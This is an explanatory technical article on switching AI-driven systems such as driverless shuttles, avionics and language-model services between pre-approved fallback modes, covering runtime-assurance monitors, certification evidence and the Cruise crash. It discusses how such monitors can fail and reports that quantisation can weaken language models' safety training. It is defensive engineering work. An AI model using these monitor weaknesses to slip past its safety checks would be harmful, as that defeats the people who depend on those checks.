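# Switching deployed AI systems between pre-certified operating modes under load or fault

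## What operating modes are and why a deployed AI system switches between them

An operating mode is a configuration of a system (its components, settings and limits), together with a stated promise about what the system does and the conditions under which that promise holds. Most machines with a computer inside have several modes. An airliner's software has modes for taxiing, take-off, climb and level flight. A family car switches between driver control and cruise control, and has a "limp home" mode for when an engine sensor fails. In *System Mode Changes*, Burns sorts modes into normal, exceptional and degraded. The system enters normal modes regularly. Exceptional modes are ones that designers plan for but that may never occur, such as a car tightening the seat belts when a crash looks imminent. In degraded modes, errors force the system to drop some of its work and maintain only safety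 and minimum function.

An AI system has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. Its behaviour on untested inputs is hard to predict. One approach is to use it anyway and keep a simpler or more limited fallback mode ready for when the operator can no longer trust the better mode or lacks the resources to run it. The switching logic consists of the monitor and the rule that together determine which mode is active.

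The argument for building systems this way predates the current interest in learned components. Knight and Strunk (2005), in *Assured Reconfiguration*, made it for ordinary avionics software, where the permitted rate of catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. They considered requirements of this kind essentially impossible to demonstrate. They proposed that not every function should need ultra-high assurance, because a system can occasionally run with reduced but safe functionality. Strunk and Knight (2006), in *Dependability through Assured Reconfiguration in Embedded System Software*, acknowledge that once the safety argument depends on switching to something simpler, the switch has to work with very high assurance. This moves part of the burden of assurance from the complicated component to the switch.

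### An invented example: the yard shuttle

In this invented example, a driverless shuttle carries workers around a fenced logistics yard, which it shares with forklifts and people on foot. A learned planner picks the path and speed, using a neural network that processes camera and lidar (laser range-finder) data. One onboard computer does all the processing, and one remote operator in the yard office looks after several shuttles. Each shuttle has four modes.

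| Mode | What steers | Speed | Promise | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | Learned planner | Up to 6 m/s | Drives the route and steers around obstacles | All sensors work; planner output is sound and on time |
| Reduced speed | Learned planner | Up to 2 m/s | Same, more slowly | As above, but one camera may be missing |
| Route following | Written rules | Up to 2 m/s | Follows a stored line, stops for anything on it, never steers around | Lidar and positioning work |
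| Controlled stop | Written rules | Brakes from up to 6 m/s at 2 m/s² | Halts in its lane and stays there | Brakes and steering work; the lane is clear for the braking distance |

If a forklift is parked on the line, the planner goes around it and the route follower waits behind it, but both meet the requirement that matters, which is not to hit the forklift. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, call this relation analytic redundancy, in which two systems may give different outputs so long as both meet the given requirements. One of their examples is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin in most respects but keeps the passengers alive. An identical copy would be a worse backup for the planner, because it would repeat any design mistake in the original.

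### What "certified" means

A pre-certified mode is one that an authority, or an assessor working to a recognised standard, accepted before it could enter service. By law, an airline may not fly passengers in an aircraft whose design lacks the authority's certificate, and the maker of an infusion pump needs a regulator's clearance or an equivalent certificate before selling it. The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on how serious a failure could be. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) describes the levels used in DO-178B, a standard for airborne software. An error in a level A task might cause the loss of the aircraft, while an error in a level D task might at worst be inconvenient.

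The rules for learned components are still unsettled, even in nuclear power, aviation and space. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, surveys guidance on AI in these fields. According to the paper, this guidance consists of regulators' concept papers, a proposed rule and a process standard still in development, which do not make up one certification regime.

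Language-model services have no legal equivalent. A provider may test a configuration thoroughly and invite outsiders to help, but no authority certifies it before the public uses it. The modes of such a service are at most pre-evaluated, meaning that the developer tested them before use without outside certification.

Research papers use the word more loosely, which can mislead a reader who comes from a regulated industry. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) puts green check marks on the "pre-certified" parts of its design. The marks are based on a mathematical argument about a model of the machine. An applicant could submit that argument to an authority as evidence, but the authority would still have to accept it. The shuttle example assumes that an assessor accepted all four modes, which is a generous assumption for the two that rely on the learned planner.

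### Faults and load

Apart from routine changes of phase, a system switches modes either because part of it has failed or is behaving unsafely, or because demand exceeds its capacity.

The terms for describing how systems fail are fairly settled. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the point at which the delivered service departs from correct service. If mud covers one of the shuttle's lenses, the mud is the fault, the forklift missing from the planner's picture of the yard is the error, and driving at the forklift is the failure. The system tries to switch modes after the error and before the failure. Learned components fit these terms slightly less well, since a network can behave unsafely with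 every part intact, doing exactly what its training produced, and designers of switching schemes have to treat that as a fault too.

A system is under load when all its parts work but demand exceeds what it can handle in time. When the yard fills up at shift change, a shuttle's planner has to track sixty moving objects instead of the usual ten, and its calculation no longer finishes in time. The remote operator can also be overloaded, for example when three shuttles need a decision in the same minute. In a language-model service, load means more requests than the processors can answer at acceptable speed.

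Faults and load call for different fallbacks. After a fault, the fallback must not depend on the part that failed, while under load it must use less of whatever is scarce. The shuttle's reduced-speed mode can be a reasonable response to load, since a slower vehicle can tolerate a slower planner, but it is a bad response to a defect in the planner, because the same planner still steers the vehicle. Route following avoids the planner and needs little computing time. But it halts behind every stray pallet, and if each halt needs the operator's attention, switching the fleet to route following makes a shortage of operators worse. After an overload, the system can return to the better mode once demand falls, because that mode still works as well as before, but after a fault somebody or something must first establish that the cause is gone.

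Overload and faults can be hard to tell apart in practice. An endless loop in the planner's software makes a calculation overrun its time, just as a crowded yard does, and a timer trips in both cases. Burns argues that a task that runs longer than its expected bound can itself be considered faulty, and that changing modes on an overrun is therefore a form of graceful degradation after a partial failure. When the cause is unclear at the moment of switching, the cautious choice is to assume a fault.

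### Switching and updating

A mode switch selects a configuration that has already been approved, whereas an update introduces a new one. Loading new weights into the shuttle's planner is an update, and so is raising a mode's speed limit or moving a threshold in the switching logic, even if the change takes a fraction of a second and nobody on board notices. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish fault tolerance from maintenance, which involves an outside agent, and remote reloading of software is one of their examples of maintenance. The distinction matters because approval covers a particular set of configurations, so after an update somebody has to determine which of the old evidence still applies.

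Simplex, the best-known switching design, began at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as a way to make updates safe. Sha and colleagues motivate it with anecdotes from factories. In one, a research department had a better process running in a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company and the last attempt to modify that code had taken the whole process down. Replicated computers that vote do not help here. If the plant upgrades a minority of them, the upgrade has no effect, and if it upgrades a majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. With Simplex, the plant can try the new component online even though it may contain errors. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it for the same purpose, changing control software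 while the system runs.

Some recent designs combine a mode switch with an update. In the design by Phan and colleagues, a baseline controller takes over when the neural network proposes a dangerous action, and the network is then retrained while the baseline controller drives. Switching back to the network is therefore also an update, because the network has changed. They argue that the baseline controller and the module that overrides the network stay the same, so they will stop the new network's dangerous actions as they did the old one's. That is a fair argument about safety, provided those two parts work as their designers claim, but it does not cover anything else the mode was supposed to guarantee. If an assessor had accepted the shuttle's full-speed mode partly for how smoothly it drives among pedestrians, that evidence would concern a network that is no longer on board.

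In 1989, *Mode change protocols for priority-driven preemptive scheduling*, by Sha, Rajkumar and colleagues, defined a mode change as deleting tasks, adding tasks or changing task parameters while a system runs. Simplex followed in the 1990s, and Lui Sha restated it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. It is the standard example of runtime assurance, in which an unverified component is monitored in operation and overridden when needed to keep it within safe limits. Strunk and Knight's work on assured reconfiguration, from *Assured Reconfiguration of Embedded Real-Time Software* (2004) to their 2006 paper, offered a framework for formally verifying moves among a predetermined set of configurations. Work on load includes Vestal's 2007 proposal that one task could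 have several execution-time bounds, each assured to a different level of confidence. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022) identifies Vestal's paper as the first on verifying a mixed-criticality system, one whose tasks share a computer but need different levels of assurance.

### Three claims

Anyone who proposes a switching scheme has to support three claims: that each mode is safe under its conditions, that the system leaves a mode in time when those conditions stop holding, and that the changeover itself is safe. The first claim can be true while the other two are false, as the shuttle example shows.

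A shuttle is travelling at 6 m/s in full-speed mode when a forklift backs out and stops 14 m ahead, and the planner fails to register it. The distance needed to stop from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), so a controlled stop at 2 m/s² takes 36/4, or 9 m. The shuttle will avoid the forklift if it starts braking with more than 9 m clear. But if one second passes before the monitor detects the problem and the brakes engage, the shuttle covers 6 m and has 8 m left. It brakes exactly as specified and still hits the forklift at 2 m/s, because the system left full-speed mode too late. A delay of less than about 0.83 seconds would have prevented the collision.

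Phan and colleagues use the same braking formula to explain the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A certificate for a fallback holds only for takeovers that begin inside that region. The second claim also covers the return to normal service. Burns mentions air traffic control systems that have day and night modes, and a past failure caused partly by the system not returning to day mode.

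For the third claim, suppose the monitor is quick, the road ahead is clear, and the shuttle switches from full speed to route following. The assessor accepted route following for speeds up to 2 m/s, but the shuttle enters that mode at 6 m/s. Slowing to 2 m/s takes two seconds and 8 m of road. Neither mode's approval covers this slowdown, because the planner is no longer in control and the route follower is outside its accepted conditions. Someone has to design the slowdown and gather evidence for it separately.

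The computer inside the shuttle has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it must issue a steering command every 100 milliseconds, and the planner needs at most 70 milliseconds and the route follower at most 40. Either can finish in time on its own. But if the software starts the route follower while letting the planner finish a calculation it has just begun, the two can take 110 milliseconds in total. The command then misses its deadline, and the shuttle can travel another 60 cm at the old steering angle. This problem is well known in real-time computing. Burns and Davis point out that a system can meet all its deadlines in every mode and still miss some during a mode change, and Burns adds that the load is typically higher when the old and new modes overlap than in either mode alone.

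Knight and Strunk require roughly these claims of any reconfiguration: the new configuration suits the circumstances, the change finishes within its time bound, and a stated safety property (the invariant) holds throughout. However, they measure the time from when an application signals that a change is needed. In the forklift example, the delay also includes the time before any signal, when the planner was wrong and the monitor had not yet detected the error. A proof that every reconfiguration finishes on time would therefore leave part of the second claim unproven.

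The work also grows faster than the number of modes, because each permitted change from one mode to another needs its own evidence. Four modes allow up to twelve such changes and eight allow up to fifty-six, though a designer can forbid many of them.

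## Choosing the modes and certifying each one

Every extra mode adds changeovers that someone has to prove safe, so a designer wants the smallest set of modes that covers every likely failure. The designer can find that set by starting from the failures. Starting from configurations that sound useful (fast, economical, quiet) tends to produce a long list that still leaves some failure uncovered.

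### From hazards to modes

The designer first lists the hazards, which are the ways the system could injure someone or cause serious loss, and the failures that could lead to them. For each failure, the designer then decides which functions must survive it. The yard shuttle must be able to avoid hitting anything after any failure. Keeping to the route matters less, and steering around obstacles is a convenience. Finally, the designer finds a mode that preserves the necessary functions without using whatever has failed.

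| Failure | What still works | What must survive | Mode that covers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One camera blocked | Planner, lidar, positioning | Avoiding collisions, keeping to the route | Reduced speed |
| Planner unsound or late | Lidar, positioning, written rules | Avoiding collisions, keeping to the route | Route following |
| Lidar or positioning lost | Brakes, steering | Avoiding collisions | Controlled stop |
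| Onboard computer dead | Brakes, if something else can apply them | Avoiding collisions | None |

The last row shows a gap in the shuttle's design. One computer runs all four modes, including the controlled stop, so if it fails at 6 m/s, nothing applies the brakes. A common remedy is a brake that a spring applies unless a working computer holds it off. But a spring brake stops the shuttle without steering it, and perhaps more abruptly than the controlled stop. It is therefore a fifth mode, which needs its own guarantee and evidence.

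The same table can show that a mode is unnecessary. Without the reduced-speed mode, a muddy camera would make the shuttle switch to route following, which is safe but halts more often. Whether the reduced-speed mode is worth keeping depends on how often the cameras get muddy.

For each mode that remains, the designer writes down the promise, the entry conditions, the resources and the limits. For route following, the sheet might look like this:

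| Item | Route following |
| --- | --- |
| Promise | Follows the stored line and halts before anything lying on it |
| Entry conditions | Speed at most 2 m/s, within 30 cm of the line, lidar and positioning healthy |
| Resources | Up to 40 ms of computing in every 100 ms; no cameras, no radio link |
| Limits | Never above 2 m/s, never leaves the line, calls the operator after five minutes at a halt |

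The entry conditions can be stricter than the conditions for staying in the mode, and designers easily forget them. A shuttle arriving at 6 m/s fails the speed condition here, so it has to slow down in another mode first.

### Why the set should be small

In a set of n modes, each mode could change to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible changeovers. Four modes give 12 and ten give 90. Each direction counts separately because stopping and resuming pose different problems. Adding one mode to a set of n adds 2n changeovers, so an eleventh mode adds 20.

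These figures are upper limits. If the system may only move to more limited modes while in service, and returns to better ones only after an inspection, the count halves, to 45 for ten modes. Allowing only a step to the next mode down would leave nine, but a severe failure would then take the system through intermediate modes whose conditions it no longer meets. For example, a shuttle that has lost its lidar should not pass through route following on its way to a stop.

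### Airbus: dropping protections step by step

Airbus airliners since the A320 have been fly-by-wire, meaning computers sit between the pilot's sidestick and the control surfaces. The computers follow one of three main sets of rules, which Airbus calls laws.

| Law | What the sidestick commands in pitch | Protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls) | Limits on load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack and speed |
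| Alternate | Load factor | Load-factor limit stays; the others go or weaken into tendencies that the pilot can override |
| Direct | Position of the control surface | None, though stall and overspeed warnings remain |

In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. To do this they need reliable readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When several sensors or computers fail, those readings may no longer be reliable, and a protection acting on a false reading is itself a hazard. In October 2008, bad angle-of-attack data led the computers of a Qantas A330 to pitch the nose down in cruise, injuring more than a hundred people. To avoid this hazard, alternate law removes the protections that depend on the doubtful inputs and keeps the load-factor limit. Air France flight 447 was in alternate law when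 it stalled over the Atlantic in 2009.

On the A320 family, alternate law normally gives way to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear. Below direct law, the crew can use a mechanical backup, the trim wheel and rudder pedals, to keep the aircraft flying while they try to restore the computers. Each step down relies on fewer working parts and leaves more of the work to the pilots. The scheme therefore depends on having a competent person at the controls, which designers of most driverless systems cannot assume.

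### DIANA: choosing a configuration before departure

Airliners also show how to choose among configurations of the computers themselves. In integrated modular avionics, a few standard computing modules each host several applications, and each application has its own partition, an isolated share of memory and processor time. A configuration assigns each application to a module. Engel, Jenn and colleagues describe in *Enhanced Dispatchability of Aircrafts using Multi-Static Configurations* how DIANA, a European research project, let an aircraft select one of several configurations at start-up. The motive was economic, since an aircraft may not take off unless everything on its Minimum Equipment List works, and one failed module can therefore ground it far from a spare part.

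Their example has five applications on four modules. Application A needs three copies and B needs two, while D and E are not essential. When module 4 fails, one copy of A is lost. The alternative configuration runs the third copy of A on module 3 in place of D, and does not run E. The aircraft can fly in this configuration, and D and E are restored after the repair.

The modules have to agree on which configuration to load, because running different configurations in two halves of an aircraft would be worse than grounding it. Each module tests itself at power-on and sends the result to the others. A faulty module may send different results to different neighbours (a Byzantine fault), but DIANA's protocol still ensures that all healthy modules end up with the same set of results. With signed messages, it needs f + 2 modules and f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faulty modules. The modules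 then look up the configuration for those results in a fixed list and reboot if it differs from the active one. The crew learns of the change but does not have to confirm it.

Engel and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the protocol is correct, then found that the proof depended heavily on one assumption. An earlier proposal had replaced signatures with checksums, which take little computing time, and used a different key for each pair of modules. The team showed that a faulty sender could then leave two healthy modules with conflicting information, so they used public-key signatures, which take a lot of computing time.

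They think the method could work in flight, but set that aside because it would introduce new safety challenges. Several of these are easy to guess, because reconfiguring on the ground is simpler. The aircraft is not moving, and no module has to hand a half-finished calculation to another. There is also plenty of time, with the demonstrators' overall limits ranging from twenty seconds to three minutes. If no configuration fits, the aircraft can safely stay at the gate, an option it doesn't have in the air. Every configuration also starts from a reboot, so ten configurations need evidence for ten start-ups rather than for the ninety possible changeovers between them.

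Certifying the configurations themselves takes no less work. Engel and colleagues describe each one as a system of its own, which engineers have to define, integrate and validate separately. The project team specified a tool to help with this but lacked the time and money to build it. They instead integrated the configurations by hand for two modest demonstrators, a simplified flight warning system and a cabin air-conditioning system, each on three nodes.

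### When the switch itself fails

The switching machinery belongs on the list of hazards too. SCARLETT, a related European project, planned to move applications from a failed module to a spare one. In *Preliminary Design of Future Reconfigurable IMA Platforms*, Bieber, Brunel and colleagues considered what would happen if each function in this process produced nothing or produced something wrong. If the fault detector reports nothing, the only effect is that the aircraft's failed module is not replaced. If it reports a healthy module as failed, a separate test of the module should catch the error and stop the process. If the loader puts the wrong software on the spare, a monitor should detect it. They also tried to avoid hosting a function and its safeguard on the same computer, since one failure would remove both.

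They rated a missing reconfiguration as having no safety effect and an erroneous one as hazardous to catastrophic. This makes sense for SCARLETT, where an aircraft that fails to reconfigure is no worse off than an ordinary aircraft with a dead module. The same ratings would be wrong for the shuttle, because its switch keeps a bad planner from driving it into people. Failing to switch can therefore be as deadly as switching wrongly.

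### Reconfiguring in operation

Recent German work has simulated reconfiguration in flight rather than at the gate. In *From Architecture Models to a Target Platform*, Lukić, Nöldeke and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replaced a running partition with a spare. The original located nearby aircraft from their radio broadcasts, and the spare used cameras and object detection. The team specified both configurations at design time and made the switch by typing commands into an emulator. They note that DO-297, the guidance for modular avionics, does not rule out reconfiguration at run time or explicitly discuss it.

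A year later, in *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Reconfiguration in Integrated Modular Avionics*, Lukić, Durak and colleagues (2025) used worst-case execution times from an operating system's certification documents to calculate that replacing one failed partition takes about 186 microseconds. In a simulated run with three failures, the braking application missed one of 5,000 executions. In another run they replaced eleven of twelve partitions, and the remaining partition, which was not involved in the changes, also missed an execution. Eleven replacements would take just over 2 milliseconds, slightly longer than one partition's time slot, which fits their explanation that the delays accumulated. The 186 microseconds leave out the call that changes a partition's mode, for which the documents give no fixed worst case, so the figure is a useful estimate but not yet a bound that an assessor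 could rely on.

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart want avionics to generate new configurations in flight. In *Adaptive Avionics System for Multi-agent Computing Resource Sharing under Failures*, Tamaoki, Khamvilai and colleagues (2024) flew a six-rotor drone, disabled the onboard computer that was setting its waypoints, and had a laptop on the ground take over while a separate flight controller kept the drone stable. The platform's design includes a software component to approve newly generated configurations, but it was not operational, so for safety the team used two configurations they had written and tested beforehand. A later Stuttgart paper, *Automatic Configuration and In-Mission Re-Configuration in Avionics Systems* (Homolya, Kühn and colleagues), focuses on cabin equipment such as lighting and entertainment and states that it does not intend to reconfigure safety-critical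 flight controls.

### Choosing the last-resort mode

One mode has to be the last resort. It should depend on as few parts as possible, and the system should be able to enter it from every other mode and stay in it until help arrives. It cannot have the usual entry conditions, because the system would have no other mode to choose if they failed. If the lane ahead of the shuttle is too short for a full stop, braking is still the best action, even though the shuttle is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. The specification should also state the weaker guarantee that applies in such cases.

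Many designers choose "stop" as a fallback mode without much thought, but they need to know which hazards remain after the system has stopped, and for how long. Stopping suits a shuttle in a fenced yard or a robot arm in a cage, but not an aircraft in flight, a ventilator, or a pump delivering the drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. A car can stop safely at a quiet kerb but not on a level crossing.

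On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from reports by a law firm and an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to investigate. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote assistance contractors connected within five seconds, but after the car had started moving again.

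After a collision, the car could either make an emergency stop or pull over. According to Cruise, the car pulled over because it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. A map error contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. The consultancy found no hardware or software failure. The dragging ended when a check on vehicle motion detected a wheel slipping against the trapped pedestrian, and the car entered a degraded mode that brought it gradually to a stop. The investigators thought the dragging might otherwise have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

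Cruise's cars were designed to pull over because a driverless car stopped in a live lane is a hazard to traffic, and the company had already clashed with the city over cars that obstructed emergency crews. Robotaxi companies call the state they aim for a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable, stopped condition and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. The weakness in Cruise's scheme was that it used the car's perception to choose between the two responses when that perception was least reliable. The pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the car's body partly hid her from the lidar.

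When the diagnosis is uncertain, a designer can ask which response would do less harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Staying put after a harmless bump blocks a lane for a few minutes, but pulling over with somebody under the car can kill her. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. Cruise changed the software in a recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation, lists 950 affected vehicles and quotes Cruise's statement that a car with the new software would have remained stationary.

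### Evidence for simple modes

Assessors can certify modes built from written rules largely by proof and inspection. For the shuttle's controlled stop, the central proof is the braking formula, which gives a stopping distance of 9 m from full speed. The proof is about a model of the shuttle, so the assessor also needs evidence from a test track that the model fits. If wet concrete and a full load cut the deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 12 m and the promised 9 m is wrong. Reviewers can trace each line of code to a requirement, and testers can exercise every branch.

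Proving that a mode meets its specification also doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification. The software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 broadly followed its specification, which was dangerous.

Developers can formally prove properties of learned components only when the components are small. Researchers have done so for the networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have about 300 neurons each. But the computing time can grow explosively with network size, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. The shuttle's planner is far larger. For a component like that, the developer has to claim that the failure rate is below a specific number under specific conditions, and support the claim statistically.

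### How many failure-free hours

Suppose a system has probability p of failing dangerously in any given hour, independently from hour to hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a developer wants to show that the failure probability is below p, then n has to be large enough that a system as bad as p would be unlikely to get through the test by luck. Let α be the chance of such luck that the assessor will tolerate, so that 99% confidence means α = 0.01. The requirement is then

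(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small gives

n ≥ ln(1/α)/p.

At 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 4.6.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, running nonstop | 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

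One failure during the test raises the requirement by nearly half, to about 6.6/p. The formula also assumes that the test conditions match real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that nobody changes the system during the test. A software update therefore resets the count of test hours to zero, unless the developer can show why the old hours still count.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that these numbers make the reliability of life-critical software impossible to measure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* also rules out the obvious workarounds. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend, but the extrapolation runs so far past the data that nobody can check it. Another is redundancy, where the argument applies directly to mode switching.

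Say the shuttle's planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails once in 100,000 takeovers. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and a large fleet could test each rate separately. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches every mistake and the fallback's failures are independent of the planner's. Heavy rain can blind the cameras and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. Measuring how often both fail together would take the billions of hours of operation that the multiplication was supposed to avoid. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson also gave reason to doubt independence, because 27 separately written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

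Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot quantify the reliability of such software, not that the software is unreliable. Aviation handles this by accepting evidence about how the developers worked and what the code contains. Much of that evidence is missing for a large neural network, which has no readable lines of code to trace to requirements. A fallback that people can analyse is still valuable, because physics and inspection can support the case for it as well as test hours. But the designer cannot claim credit for independence without giving reasons.

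### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for learned components in the form of an aviation requirement. An authority first publicly sets δ, the acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of input variation the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests whether the system's failure probability stays below δ within ε, without needing access to the network's internals.

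The test starts from an input that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian, and generates many random variations of it. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the developer can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

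Using the normal curve to estimate events too rare to observe is the step that might avoid the billions of hours, but it is also the weakest step. A distribution can pass a normality test in the middle, where the data are, and still depart from the normal curve far out in the tail. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the small ACAS Xu networks, where the estimates came within 1% of exact values. That is respectable at everyday probabilities, but it is hardly evidence about one in a billion. They acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the normality test when the inputs contain random typing errors, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic inputs.

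The margin is also a problem. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from the true value, and suggest that a developer can use it to calculate in advance the sample size for δ = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. A margin of t needs ln(1/α)/(2t²) samples, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01. At a billion images per second, that takes 73 years. The target is also per operating hour, while the test yields a probability per varied image, and a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour. Their worked example, an emergency braking system, sets out the procedure but gives no measured failure rate.

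At more modest failure rates the scheme looks more usable, and it fits mode switching well. The range ε can serve as the entry condition for a learned mode, and Levy and Perl suggest that a monitor should trigger a fallback whenever conditions leave that range. Their certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar inputs. The test also starts from correctly classified images, so it does not count pedestrians the network misses in perfect light, and the developer would have to measure that rate separately.

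### Compressed models need their own evidence

A natural fallback under load is a version of the same model that needs less computation. Developers make one by quantisation (storing the network's numbers with fewer bits), by pruning (removing some of its connections), or by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one. The resulting model can behave differently from the original, so the original's evidence may not be enough to certify it.

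In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues found that compressed language models with almost the same benchmark scores as the originals changed many individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in the average score but may not cancel out for safety, since a new error could involve a pedestrian while a new correct answer involves a parked van.

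*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025), by Kharinaev and colleagues, tested safety behaviour directly in 66 quantised variants of four language models. It found that quantisation could weaken safety training, whether developers applied it after training or during it. No method was consistently best across models, bit widths and benchmarks. *Q-resafe* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, also found safety losses in quantised models, and tested how they varied with the calibration data, the sample inputs that some methods use to decide how to round. A mode's specification therefore has to name the quantisation method and calibration data as well as the bit width, and changing the method or the data is an update.

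A small safety benchmark can miss a large increase in harmful answers. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to one harmful request in 1,000, and the compressed model gives none in a test of 500. By the formula above, the compressed model's true rate could still be 0.9%, nine times the original's. Running both models on the same inputs and having people examine every case where they disagree is more informative. This shows where the behaviour changed, but only for the inputs tested.

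### Rarely used modes gather little evidence

Field experience accumulates in the modes that need it least. If 100 shuttles each drive 2,000 hours a year, nearly all of it at full speed, a year without a dangerous failure supports a claim that the failure rate in that mode is below about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each shuttle makes a controlled stop once in 1,000 hours, the fleet makes only 200 in the year. Even 200 successful stops would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 43 fails.

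Cruise's record provided even less evidence. The data that NHTSA reviewed included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, but only five in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian. Even if the cars had responded correctly after all five collisions, that would have ruled out only failure rates above 60%, at 99% confidence.

Operators can gather evidence on purpose, for example by having a shuttle make a controlled stop at the start of every shift, which also reveals a worn brake before an emergency. But a stop on a dry morning in an empty lane doesn't represent the stops that matter, which happen at full load, in bad weather, with something already broken. For those, the assessor has to rely on tests with deliberately introduced faults and on proofs of the parts of the mode that are simple enough to prove correct.

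## Deciding when to switch after a fault or unsafe behaviour

A certified fallback protects people only if the system enters it early enough for it to work. Simplex turns that requirement into a test that a computer can repeat many times a second. In the yard shuttle, the learned planner is the advanced controller and the controlled stop is the baseline controller. The decision module determines which controller's commands reach the motor and brakes.

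### The one-step test

A shuttle that has not hit anything may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time, so the decision module checks whether the shuttle is in the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues define this region as the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves if it starts in one of them under the baseline controller.

At each check, the planner proposes a command and the decision module computes which states the shuttle could reach before the next check. The command goes through only if all of those states are recoverable; otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

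Phan and colleagues list three ways to do the calculation. If the physical model has no randomness, the module can simulate one step. Otherwise, it can compute all the states reachable within one step. The designer can also shrink the recoverable region in advance by the furthest the system could move in one step, and have the module switch whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region. This third way needs the least computing, but it ignores what the planner proposed, so the module switches more often than necessary.

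The safety argument is by induction. The shuttle starts in the recoverable region, for example at rest with nothing touching it. Suppose it is in the region at some later check. If the test passes, every state until the next check is recoverable, so the shuttle hits nothing in between. If the test fails, the baseline controller takes over from a recoverable state and, by the definition of the region, keeps the shuttle inside it. Either way, the shuttle is still in the region at the next check.

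This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network of any size. In the original form of Simplex, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch, and returning control to the planner requires a separate rule.

### What the argument assumes

The induction is sound, but it rests on assumptions that a real shuttle can violate.

Switching this way assumes that the decision module has the shuttle's true state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the full state, and they warn that reconstructing it from past observations is error-prone. If the lidar gets no reflection from a matt black forklift, the module classifies the lane as safe even if its logic is correct, because its input shows an empty lane.

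It also assumes that the physical model accurately describes the shuttle and everything near it. The brakes have to achieve the stated deceleration, and the forklift has to move no faster than the model allows. The check and the brakes also have to act on time, because a delay in either lets the shuttle travel further than the test allowed for.

Finally, a fault that breaks the planner must not also break the decision module or the baseline controller. This is hard to guarantee on the shuttle because it has only one computer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests running unverified controllers on dedicated hardware for this reason. Separate computers do not help if they share a power supply, or if the planner and the monitor both receive bad data from the same dirty lidar.

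### How much road the shuttle needs

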